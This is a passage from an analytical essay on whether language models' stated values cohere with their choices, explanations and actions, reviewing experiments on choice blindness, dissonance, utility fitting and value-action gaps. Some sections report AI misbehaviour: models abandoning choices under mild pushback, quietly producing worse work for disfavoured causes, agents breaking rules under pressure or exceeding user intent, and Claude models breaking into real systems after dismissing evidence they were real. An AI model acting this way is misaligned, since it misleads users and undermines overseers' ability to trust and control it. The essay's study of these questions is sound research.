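In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but told it that the other answer was much better and that it should reconsider. Across the thirteen models that Wu tested properly in this condition, the median rate of giving in was 91.4 percent. Models that had rejected a false account of their choice abandoned the choice as soon as someone objected to it. These preferences were slight, so giving in might be ordinary politeness, and a human assistant might do the same. But if models gave in as readily on matters they claim to care about, that would be much stronger evidence against valuing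 than any mistake about which paragraph they had preferred.

Wu also reports that models accepted the false account more often when their preference was weak. This would match the finding that people are better at spotting reversals of moral answers they feel strongly about. But Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the judgment recorded in the dataset, and a model can have a strong preference that disagrees with that judgment.

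### Secret choices

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) examined how models report a choice when they have no record of it to consult. He told two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to secretly choose one option from a numbered list of ten and respond only with "DONE." Later he asked which option they had chosen.

A person who follows this instruction has a number in mind when she says she is done. Shkolnikov argues that the models had none. A model's internal state at any point depends only on its fixed parameters and the text so far, and the text up to this point was the same in every run. If the model later answers "3" in one run and "7" in another, it can't have already chosen 3 in the first and 7 in the second, because nothing differed between the runs when it was supposed to be choosing. The difference arises only when the model answers. It assigns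 a probability to each possible next word, and the software running it then draws one at random according to those probabilities.

The models' answers were spread over the ten options. When Shkolnikov instead stated in the text that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9 percent of the probability, so they could keep a secret choice once they had been given one. In one example of repeated questioning, a model that had never been given a choice answered 3, then 7, then 1, then 8, while a model that had been given option 8 answered 8 every time. Earlier researchers had taken drifting answers like the first model's as evidence that a model's belief was changing.

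Shkolnikov also let a random draw settle the choice, added the result to the conversation, and asked about the choice again. The models kept the drawn option in about 99 percent of cases, and when he asked why they had chosen it, their explanations fit whichever option had been drawn. In a separate test, he supplied both a choice and a reason for it, that 8 is an even number, and the models repeated that reason. The models could therefore report a reason they had been given, but without one they produced a reason that fit the choice.

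An explanation produced like this might still be partly true. If a model gives 7 a higher probability than the other options because people tend to think of 7 as random, then "I chose 7 because it felt random" describes something that made the answer more likely. But it can't explain why one run produced a 7 and the next a 3.

This limits what the experiment implies about valuing, because a value is a lasting tendency. If a model would refuse to help poison someone in practically every run, the tendency to refuse existed before anyone asked, and an explanation that mentions the harm to the victim might be faithful. The secret-choice experiments give us reason to distrust explanations of choices that vary from run to run, but they are much weaker evidence about choices that come out the same way every time. A model that can write private reasoning before it replies could also make a real secret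 choice by writing down a number there.

Random draws can also make a model give an answer that it ranked lower than another. In a second experiment, Shkolnikov showed the models a twenty-line equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether more than five entries recorded a warning. When the draw could produce a false answer, about one answer in five was false, even in cases where the model had given the true answer a higher probability. If asked to explain such an answer, the model might give a good defense of something that happened by chance. Researchers should therefore check whether an explanation is faithful by comparing it with many runs.

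### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

The studies described so far tested whether models explain their choices correctly. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model changes its attitudes to fit what it has done, as dissonance theory says people do. They had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him as a leader. In control runs, the model wrote about the normal distribution in statistics instead. Before the ratings, the researchers told the model to ignore the previous task and give its true view, based on its broad knowledge of the world.

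The second of two studies had 900 runs. In half of them, the researchers told the model that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful to them. In the other half, they told it which kind to write. They scaled the ratings so that 0 is the average of all the runs and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| | Told it could choose | Instructed |
|---|---|---|
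| Rating after an essay for Putin | 1.24 | 0.85 |
| Rating after an unrelated essay | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| Rating after an essay against Putin | −1.08 | −0.91 |
| Gap between the first and last | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| The same gap as an effect size, d | 4.18 | 3.23 |

Writing the essays changed GPT-4o's ratings a great deal in both conditions, and about a third more when the model had supposedly chosen which essay to write. Lehr and colleagues tested whether it had just written better essays in that condition by having another model, Claude 3.5, grade them. Controlling for the grades made no notable difference to the result. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of a human sense of self, because responding to having chosen something makes sense only if there is someone who chose.

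The effect sizes are much larger than human ones, but the two aren't comparable, because d depends on the spread within each group. In a human experiment, the spread comes from differences between people's answers, whereas here it comes from one model answering the same questions repeatedly, which varies much less. A fairly modest change in the model's answers can therefore produce a very large d.

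When the model had no choice, the gap was 1.76, about three quarters of its size with choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that much of this gap may simply come from the model continuing the text it is given. If that text contains several paragraphs of praise for Putin, more praise is likely to follow.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, think this is the whole explanation. They repeated the first study three times, except that in some runs the user supplied the essay instead of GPT-4o writing it. The ratings moved toward the essay's position in both cases. If an essay that someone else wrote can shift a model's ratings, the shift can't depend on a need to be consistent with its own conduct. Cummins and colleagues add that trivial changes in a prompt's wording or formatting can strongly affect what a model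 writes, so an unexpected effect of the word "choose" is no reason to attribute a self to the model.

In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues object that they had claimed only that GPT-4o *mimics* human dissonance, and had explicitly said this doesn't make it sentient. They also offer new data that they say invalidate the evidence against them.

Cummins and colleagues' original criticism leaves a gap because they repeated only the first study, in which every prompt offered the model a choice. Without comparison runs in which the model was ordered to write the essay, they can explain why an essay changes the ratings but not why it changes them more after a supposed choice. Their point that everything a model does depends on the text in front of it doesn't help much, because it leaves open which features of the text mattered. Similarly, everything a person does depends on her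 brain, but it is still worth asking whether she responded to a threat or to a joke. Lehr and colleagues varied more than choice, since in the free-choice prompt they also told the model that they already had plenty of one kind of essay and needed the other. Their case would be stronger if the effect survived many different ways of offering a choice and giving an order.

### Sticking to one's own answer

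Another study suggests that a model can respond differently to text depending on who wrote it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B two thousand questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two possible answers. They then let it answer again, usually with advice that supposedly came from another model. They left its first answer visible in some cases and replaced it with "xx" in others.

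Gemma changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5 percent of the time when it couldn't. The effect disappeared when the researchers said that the same answer had come from a different model. Gemma then switched 33.2 percent of the time with the answer visible and 31.3 percent with it hidden.

This is compatible with what Cummins and colleagues found, since an essay could influence a model regardless of who wrote it, but have more influence when the model wrote it. It is still evidence against treating authorship as irrelevant in general. Kumaran and colleagues interpret their result as a drive for self-consistency, and compare it to people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it.

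They also checked whether the model was simply copying. On questions about which of two numbers was even, which it always got right, they replaced its answer with the wrong one. It abandoned the planted answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for its real answers. So it was checking the answer against the question, but it still kept about a quarter of the planted mistakes, which looks a little like choice blindness. (These figures include trials in which the advice may have encouraged it to.)

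A model that prefers its own earlier answers will be verbally coherent whether or not those answers were good. This coherence is also fragile, because the same model overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, contrary advice reduced its confidence by about two and a half times as much as the rules of probability would justify. Wu's models similarly defended the record of their choices and then abandoned those choices under pressure.

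### A textbook effect

Lehr and colleagues consider GPT-4o's extra shift in attitude after a supposed choice the most human part of their result. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) describes the study as a test of whether a model would mimic patterns "routinely observed" in people. But when 39 laboratories tested students in a similar way, reminding them that they could refuse made no detectable difference to their attitudes, so GPT-4o matched the textbook effect more closely than the students did.

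GPT-4o may have learned the effect from its training text, which presumably includes decades of articles and lecture notes on dissonance. Nearly all of these report that freely chosen acts change attitudes more than forced ones, and a prompt that closely follows the standard procedure might lead the model to produce the standard result. If so, the model is repeating what psychologists have written, and its result doesn't independently support dissonance theory. The Harmon-Joneses nevertheless cite the result in the theory's defense (Eddie Harmon-Jones co-wrote the GPT-4o study).

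There is some evidence, though, that having read about dissonance isn't enough. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Gemma 2 9B, play participants in classic experiments, including the one with the pegs. Some characters had only a memory and a description of the situation. Others also answered a series of questions based on a theory. A character based on Festinger's theory listed its attitudes and beliefs, looked for conflicts with its behavior, and picked a way to resolve them. One based on Bem's asked what kind of person it was, what kind of situation this was, and what such a person would do. One based on Aronson's looked only for conflicts that threatened its idea of itself as moral or competent.

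The characters rated how enjoyable the pegs were on a scale from −5 to +5. The researchers raised the payments to $5 and $200 to allow for modern prices.

| | Small payment | Large payment | No payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in 1959 | 1.35 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| Festinger character | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Aronson character | 0.77 | 0.39 | −0.81 |
| Bem character | 0.94 | −0.02 | −0.46 |
| Character with no theory | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.40 |

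The characters with no theory did not show the famous pattern, in which the smaller payment has the larger effect. They rated the task as more enjoyable if they had agreed to call it enjoyable, whatever the payment, although Matyas and colleagues describe them as not changing their attitudes at all. This result fits Cummins and colleagues' proposal that praise in the text leads to more praise.

The other characters produced the pattern because the researchers had built it into them. At first, many of them didn't find the peg-turning boring and treated it as a form of meditation. Others helped the experimenter out of kindness and didn't care about the money. The researchers had to add memories in which the task was tedious and $5 was a very small amount. Three rival theories then gave much the same result, so the pattern doesn't reveal which process produced it. For the same reason, finding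 the pattern in GPT-4o doesn't show that the model has a self to protect.

Gemma 2 9B is much smaller than GPT-4o, and being paid to lie is different from choosing an essay topic, so GPT-4o may still have learned its response from the literature on dissonance. Researchers could test this directly by removing everything about dissonance from a model's training text and then offering the trained model a choice of essays.

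### When models describe themselves correctly

Other researchers have found language models reporting their own tendencies accurately. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on examples in which it always took the riskier of two options. The examples never mentioned risk-taking, but when later asked about itself, the model described itself as bold and inclined to take risks. Other copies, given further training on code with security flaws, reported that the code they wrote was insecure.

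These models couldn't have looked up the answer, because the training examples weren't in the conversation. It would hardly discredit a model's report if training had simply taught the model to sound like a daring person, who would naturally both take gambles and call herself bold. If the same change in the model produces both the gambles and the self-description, the description is right for a good reason, which Helen's twin can't claim. Similarly, we hope that Ines's affection for Ruth leads her both to call and to say what she does about the friendship.

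In *Self-Interpretability*, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between things such as apartments according to randomly generated preferences, which were harder for a model to guess. A model might learn, for example, to give a lot of weight to natural light and very little to quiet. When asked how much weight they gave each feature, the models answered fairly accurately. Further training in describing their preferences made them more accurate, even about preferences that this training hadn't covered.

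The random weights help show whether the models explain their choices the way Nisbett and Wilson thought people do, by asking what would plausibly lead anyone to choose that way. A model that did this would have described the preferences of a typical apartment hunter. These models reported unusual preferences, so they must have been drawing on something about themselves. They may have worked out what they would choose in various cases, but a person might do the same to find out how much she cares about quiet.

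Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models have more direct access to their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, he found the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, added it to a Claude model's processing, and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Wu points out that even the best models succeeded only about 20 percent of the time. They were unreliable, but they weren't just guessing, since they had to name the right concept from a huge range of possibilities and seldom reported one when Lindsey hadn't added any.

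In another test, Lindsey planted an out-of-place word in the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word a mistake. When he also added the word's concept to the model's earlier processing, it was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. The text was identical in both cases, so the model must have relied partly on its earlier internal state. Wu's experiment couldn't detect this kind of access to internal states. The test is also another way to produce choice blindness, because the model defended a word it hadn't chosen once its internal state made the word look like its own.

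These findings are compatible with the failures. The models in the studies by Betley and Plunkett described lasting tendencies that affected many choices, while the models that failed to mention a hint or misdescribed how they did a sum were wrong about what produced one particular answer. The example of the shopper and her stockings shows a similar difference in people.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the Claude models in the hint test and in Lindsey's study date from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may be better at describing themselves, at producing convincing stories, or both. In the studies by Betley and Plunkett, researchers could check the models' self-descriptions because they had instilled the tendencies being described. Nobody has a comparable list of the values a model acquires in ordinary training, so the only way to check its descriptions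 of those values is to compare them with its behavior.

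## Whether models' stated values hold across choices and actions

The machine half of the objection depends on the assumption that a model that talks well about its values will pass the integration test. Several research teams have checked parts of this assumption by comparing a model's choices with one another, with its stated values, and with the work it does. Their results suggest models would fail the strict version of the criterion.

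### Fitting numbers to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using a list of 500 outcomes that included getting a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer only A or B. The researchers repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, because a model may favor whichever comes first. This gave them the probability that a model would choose one outcome over another.

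They then looked for a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. Models don't always repeat their answers, so the researchers gave each outcome a bell curve with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z. Suppose the parrot has an average of 1 and a goldfish 0, both with a variance of 1. The fraction is then 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the model should choose the parrot about 76 percent of the time. If numbers like these predict a model's choices well, including choices the researchers left out when fitting them, the model is choosing roughly as if it had a single ranking of outcomes.

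As models got larger, the fit improved and they produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The largest models produced them in less than 1 percent. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

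Some of these apparent values are disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny this preference if asked directly. A model's choices can therefore fit together well and still conflict with the preferences it states.

### One hundred ladders

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that it is too easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They ask whether the preferences extend to new cases. For example, if a model prefers giving someone ten minutes of happiness to some other outcome, it should also prefer giving them ten minutes of greater happiness to that outcome.

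The researchers took 146 outcomes from the earlier list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. *Incoherent Values?*, a slide presentation by their lab, MINT, shows one of the resulting ladders. Each step describes ten minutes of feeling, rising from faint contentment through ordinary happiness to the most intense happiness a person has ever felt. After people reviewed the ladders and GPT-5.5 tested whether their order was clear, 100 ladders remained.

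Each of the seven rungs was compared with 30 fixed alternatives, twenty times each. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder outcome as that outcome improved. A curve passes if it never falls:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

Ajayi and colleagues give 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90 as an example of a passing curve. If the fifth number were 0.48, the model would choose the fifth rung slightly less often than the fourth, even though the fifth is better. The curve would then fail, although the other five steps would still rise.

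In a real failure from the slides, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between each rung of the happiness ladder and saving an alligator's life. It chose happiness less often on the fourth rung than on the third. It also chose happiness less often on the seventh rung, where the happiness exceeds the person's best moment, than on the sixth, where it equals that moment.

Across sixteen model configurations, an average of 59.5 percent of curves passed. When the models compared two rungs directly, they ordered them correctly an average of 97.3 percent of the time where the researchers measured it, so unclear ladders can't easily explain the failures. GLM-4.5 Hybrid generally picked the greater happiness when both options were happiness, but its choices didn't always reflect this preference when the alternative was an alligator. Gamblers in Las Vegas showed a similar inconsistency when they chose one bet and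 put a higher price on the other.

The clearest comparison is among three sizes of GPT-5.4, with and without written reasoning before the answer:

| | Curves that never fell, without reasoning | With reasoning | Curves with a reliable upward trend, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
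| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, and Nano with reasoning did better than Standard without it. But GLM-4.5 Hybrid fell from 79.5 to 70.7 percent with reasoning. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 did best in both conditions, which is some evidence against the claim that coherence rises with scale. But three models from one family are weak evidence against a trend across 23 models. Developers also often train small models to imitate larger ones, which Ajayi and colleagues suspect may itself make the small models more coherent.

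### What the ladder score rewards

Under a strict score, a curve fails if any of its six steps dips, so many curves can fail even if dips are rare. If each step independently had a 5 percent chance of dipping, only 0.95⁶, or 74 percent, of curves would pass. A dip rate of about one step in twelve would be enough to produce the observed average pass rate of 59.5 percent.

Ajayi and colleagues call the score "deliberately unforgiving" and report more lenient measures alongside it. When they compared each curve with the closest curve that moves in only one direction, the average fit was 0.932, where 1 is perfect. They also found a statistically reliable upward trend in 77.2 percent of curves. These results would count strongly in the models' favor on the graded version of the integration criterion, but the models would still fail the strict version.

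The score can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1 percent, but only 58.0 percent of its curves had a reliable upward trend, so at least 22 percent passed without one. Some of these may be coherent, since a person who would always save a life rather than give someone ten minutes of happiness would produce a flat curve. But a model that ignored the differences between the rungs would also pass. This may explain part of reasoning's effect on GPT-5.4, because the share of curves with a reliable upward trend fell by nine to twelve points when the models reasoned.

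Models were most consistent about life and species and least consistent about personal freedom and religion. Ajayi and colleagues attribute this difference to moral disagreement in the training text. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison used only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

Ajayi and colleagues compare the models with one another and with an ideal score near 100 percent, but not with people. Each ladder takes 4,200 questions, so the full test would be impractical for a person, but a shorter version would be feasible. People's preferences often depend on how a question is asked, so there is little reason to expect people to score close to 100 percent. Without human scores, we can't conclude from this result that models' preferences are less coherent than people's.

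Models can also give different answers to the same question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked each of 106 models 150,000 questions and found that their answers varied around a stable profile of values. They take this as evidence that models have values. But any fixed system, such as a loaded die, has a stable average over enough trials. A stable average is better evidence of valuing if it predicts what the model does in situations unlike those used to measure it.

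### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's ranking of outcomes affects the quality of its work. They fitted utilities for seven models, and the resulting rankings correctly predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. If a piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was either high or low in that model's own ranking. Three language models judged the pieces without knowing which outcome each piece would fund.

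The pieces written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because pieces written with an added plea for a strong performance beat pieces written without one 76.8 percent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model's preferences motivate it elsewhere.

This is a fair warning, but the test may require more than valuing does. Three of the four sets of outcomes concerned saving lives, and differed in whose lives or which species. A conscientious translator might prefer to fund one hospital over another and still translate equally well for both, and we would think less of her if she translated worse for the one she liked less.

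Harmful causes did affect the models' work. Pieces written for these causes won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with pieces written for no particular cause, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and that training may have given the models a tendency that affects the quality of their work as well as their answers to questions. This is some evidence of causal integration, though a model that does worse work without saying so, instead of refusing, also creates a problem for anyone relying on it.

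### Professed values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared models' stated values with the actions they choose. It tested 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 settings, each combining one of twelve countries with one of eleven topics (for example, work in India). For each value and setting, a model first rated how far it agreed with the value. In a separate task, it chose between two described actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it.

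The researchers report large gaps. Their main measure, an F1 score that runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But these figures are easy to misread. Let B be the number of cases in which a model rejected a value in both tasks, and M the number of mismatches. The score is

F1 = 2B / (2B + M)

The F1 score leaves out cases where the model endorsed the value both times, although they were the most common. Suppose a model endorses the value in both tasks in 750 cases out of 1,000, rejects it in both in 100, and gives mismatched answers in 150. Its answers match 85 percent of the time, but its F1 score is 200/350, or 0.57.

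The real figures for GPT-4o mini are close to this. Mismatch rates ranged from 14 percent for GPT-4o to 19 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some matches would occur by chance because the models endorsed most values. If the invented model's mismatches were evenly split between the two kinds, about 71 percent of its answers would match by chance alone. So the models' actions fit their stated values better than chance, but a match rate of 85 percent makes the fit look stronger than it is.

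The models also failed in different ways. In 903 cases, Claude Sonnet 4 endorsed a value and then chose the action against it, which resembles the human failure to live up to one's principles. In 203 cases, it rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's failures were almost all of this second kind, which does not resemble that human failure.

Choosing a description of an action is very different from acting. The descriptions are in the first person, and one describes deciding which doctors the speaker's family will see, though a model has no family. Some mismatches also depend on how the researchers interpreted the value. In one, a model endorsed loyalty and then chose to publicly criticize members of its religious group when it disagreed with them, which a loyal person might also do.

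### Advice after deliberation

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, studied advice-giving, which is closer to what chatbots do. They collected 4,941 situations in which someone wants guidance. For each, they asked a model whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values, such as security and achievement. They then had it write advice both directly and after four steps of written reasoning, and used other models to identify which values the advice encouraged or discouraged.

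One might expect a model that reasons first to stay closer to its stated values. In a comparison on 500 situations, three of the four models moved further from them. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean a closer match between the stated values and the advice:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct advice | 0.453 | 0.477 | 0.477 | 0.442 |
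| Advice after reasoning | 0.415 | 0.498 | 0.432 | 0.399 |
| Random labels | 0.303 | 0.307 | 0.284 | 0.302 |

Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, meaning reasoning that looks principled but doesn't make conduct match stated values. They also found that GPT-4o often mentioned values such as achievement and power in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. Rewriting the finished advice brought it closer to the stated values than correcting the reasoning did.

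Reasoning slightly widened the gap between GPT-4o's advice and its stated values. Each value was scored −1, 0 or +1, so a change from encouraging a value to being neutral about it is one step. Across the full set of situations, the model's direct advice differed from its stated values by an average of about 3.4 steps per situation, summed over the ten values. After reasoning, the difference was about 3.6 steps.

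The larger gap, which appears with or without reasoning, may partly reflect that good advice can leave out values the adviser holds. The researchers counted any value the advice didn't mention as neutral. If Ruth asked Ines whether to take a smaller flat, Ines might talk only about money and the stairs, though she also cares about Ruth's independence and safety. This measure would count her silence about them as a departure from her values. Someone can also rightly decide, after deliberating, that a value she holds has little bearing on the case. But the mismatch is harder to excuse when advice goes against a value the model said it should encourage.

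### Picking up someone else's values

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognize a value in another person's choices. The researchers showed nine models a series of choices that a user had made between AI tools. The user might always prefer a tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The value and the style predict these choices equally well. To separate the two, the researchers asked the models whether the user would pick an informal tool that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair.

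The models followed the value 30 percent of the time, and every model scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Seeing 40 earlier choices instead of five made almost no difference. The figure fell to 25 percent when the models reasoned in writing first and rose to 33 percent when the researchers told them to follow the underlying value.

The earlier choices fit either explanation, so following the style isn't obviously a mistake, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting from the value isn't always reasonable. Human participants predicted the user's choice correctly 91 percent of the time, but they did a different, related task, and the researchers had told them what the user valued. The result from explicit instruction is more revealing, because the models knew what to look for and still usually missed it. They did well when the researchers named the values, so a model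 can apply a value it has been told about and still fail to recognize it in a pattern of choices.

This benchmark shows that knowing how to talk about justice or harm is a different ability from noticing when they matter, though it doesn't measure what the models themselves value. A person who values honesty would normally notice a lie without anyone labeling it as one.

### Agents under pressure

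Many models now work as agents, carrying out tasks by running programs and using websites, so their conduct is easier to observe than a chatbot's. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap" between what models predict and how they act as agents.

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), researchers asked agents built on three models how committed they were to following their rules, then pressured the agents to break those rules. All of the agents expressed strong commitment in every run, but those built on GLM broke the rules in 6.2 percent of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5 percent, and Gemma in 2.9 percent. The agents mostly acted as they had said they would, so they would do fairly well on the graded criterion. But their statements were useless for predicting which runs would involve broken rules, because they were nearly identical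 in every run.

OpenAI's tests of its own recent models had mixed results. GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though it rarely did so. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model abandon its rules), including in longer interactions. A tendency that persists under repeated pressure is a better candidate for a value than one that disappears when a user objects. But OpenAI (2026) notes that it updated some of its alignment evaluations in September, so scores from different releases may not be comparable.

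Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low" when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In a September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company described Claude models that broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation and discounting evidence that the systems were real.

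We can't easily tell whether these models acted against a value. An actor who fires a gun in a play, believing it holds blanks, may care a great deal about not hurting people. But if she had noticed that the cartridges looked real and carried on, we would doubt how much she cared. Caring about harm involves checking for it, and the models did not check well enough.

### Consistent choices with the wrong reasons

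Language models can choose consistently and still explain their choices badly, much as cyclists can turn left but misdescribe how they do it. Freedman and Toni (2026) measured this in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each described as low, medium or high on four features, and name the feature that had mattered most. From a large set of these choices, they estimated how much weight each model gave each feature. A feature's contribution to a new choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the options on that feature.

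Suppose a model gives safety a weight of 0.8, effectiveness 1.2 and durability 0.5. Drug A is two levels safer than drug B and one level more effective, but one level less durable. Safety adds 1.6 in A's favor, effectiveness adds 1.2, and durability subtracts 0.5. The model should choose A, and safety should be its main reason.

These estimates predicted 80.4 percent of the models' choices, but the feature a model named as its reason matched the estimated main reason only 61.0 percent of the time. The difference was largest when GPT-5 nano chose software without reasoning first, with 86.5 percent of choices predicted but only 36.8 percent of stated reasons matched. When GPT-5 mini chose policies after reasoning, the corresponding figures were 89.0 and 85.2 percent.

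Some of the mismatches may be harmless. In the example, a model that named effectiveness would count as wrong, even though effectiveness contributed nearly as much as safety. The estimated weights also only summarize past choices, and the model may not have used anything like them on a given occasion. But near ties are unlikely to explain a figure as low as 36.8 percent, when picking one of the four features at random would give about 25 percent.

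Freedman and Toni describe these models as having "superficial belief," an idea they take from Schwitzgebel's work on outward patterns of behavior. On the surface account of valuing, GPT-5 nano's steady choices would count toward its valuing reliable software, even if it gave the wrong reason for them. Averaging its choices and explanations into a single score would hide any difference between them, because a model that was mediocre at both could get the same score.

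## How to tell integration from a fluent account

GPT-5 nano chose between pieces of software consistently but usually gave the wrong reason for its choices. To find out whether a value guides an agent like this, we have to examine its choices separately from its explanations. The graded version of the integration criterion, on which enough of an agent's judgments, feelings, reasoning and conduct must agree, doesn't specify how. Four additions would help:

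1. Responsiveness: the value changes the agent's choices when the relevant facts change.
2. Constraint: it limits what the agent does later, even if nobody has mentioned it.
3. Persistence: it shows in settings where the agent can't reread an earlier answer.
4. Repair: an agent that discovers a conflict changes its conduct as well as its story.

### Two agents that buy eggs

Suppose two AI agents, Alder and Birch, buy eggs for a chain of canteens. Each chooses between two farms 100 times, using descriptions of the price, the distance and the hens' living conditions. Each cites animal welfare in 95 of its 100 explanations. A researcher then deletes everything about the hens from the descriptions and has both agents choose again.

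| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations that cite welfare | 95 | 95 |
| Choices that change without the information about the hens | 70 | 4 |
| Explanations that cite welfare although deleting it changed nothing | 25 to 30 | 91 to 95 |

The last row follows from the other two. Only five of Alder's explanations leave out welfare, so Alder had cited welfare to explain at least 65 of its 70 changed choices. That leaves at most 30 explanations that cited welfare where it made no difference. Birch gave at least 91 such explanations.

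Nobody could have discovered this difference by reading the explanations. The researcher should repeat the original questions before concluding that welfare matters to Alder and not to Birch, because a language model may change a few answers even when the question stays the same. If Birch changes about four answers this time too, its talk of welfare has no detectable connection with what it buys.

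Deleting information can also miss a real influence. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) measures influence this way, and acknowledges that the method finds none when the information only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway. Suppose Birch adds up points for each farm. The hens' good conditions put Hill Farm ahead of Lake Farm by 2 points, and a lower price adds another 1.5. Deleting the information about the hens leaves Hill Farm ahead by 1.5, so Birch's choice stays the same, even though welfare counted for more than price. But if the researcher swaps the two descriptions of the hens, Hill Farm falls behind by 0.5 and Birch picks Lake Farm. The researcher should therefore try swapping as well as deleting, and include plenty of choices in which the kinder farm costs more.

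Alder's figure could mislead in other ways. An agent that preferred cruel farms would also change its choices when it could no longer identify them, so the researcher has to check that Alder chooses cruel farms less often when they can be identified. Alder might also treat good conditions for hens as a sign of fresher eggs. The researcher could rule that out by stating how fresh each farm's eggs are.

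Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on GPT-3.5 in *Walk the Talk?*. They asked it a hundred times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and it picked the woman 74 percent of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it picked the older candidate, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age, traits and skills, but never gender. GPT-3.5 resembles the recruiter who preferred Tim to Arya, except that the researchers could rerun its decision with one fact changed.

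Matton and colleagues estimate how much changing each consideration in a question shifts the model's answers, and how often the model's explanations imply that the consideration mattered. They define faithfulness as the correlation between the two. Birch would probably score badly, because its explanations focus most on the consideration that has the least effect on its answers. The method assumes that researchers can change each consideration without changing the others, which is easier in questions about invented nurses than in questions about real farms.

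### Later conduct and fresh conversations

In the egg test, someone gives the agent the facts about the hens. A value should also work when nobody points out the relevant facts. Zare points out that two agents could respond identically to the same description of a situation even though one is worse at noticing what matters in it. To test for constraint, the researcher might later ask Alder to renew a contract whose appendix mentions overcrowded sheds. If Alder reads the appendix and raises the problem, its concern for welfare is constraining what it does without a prompt.

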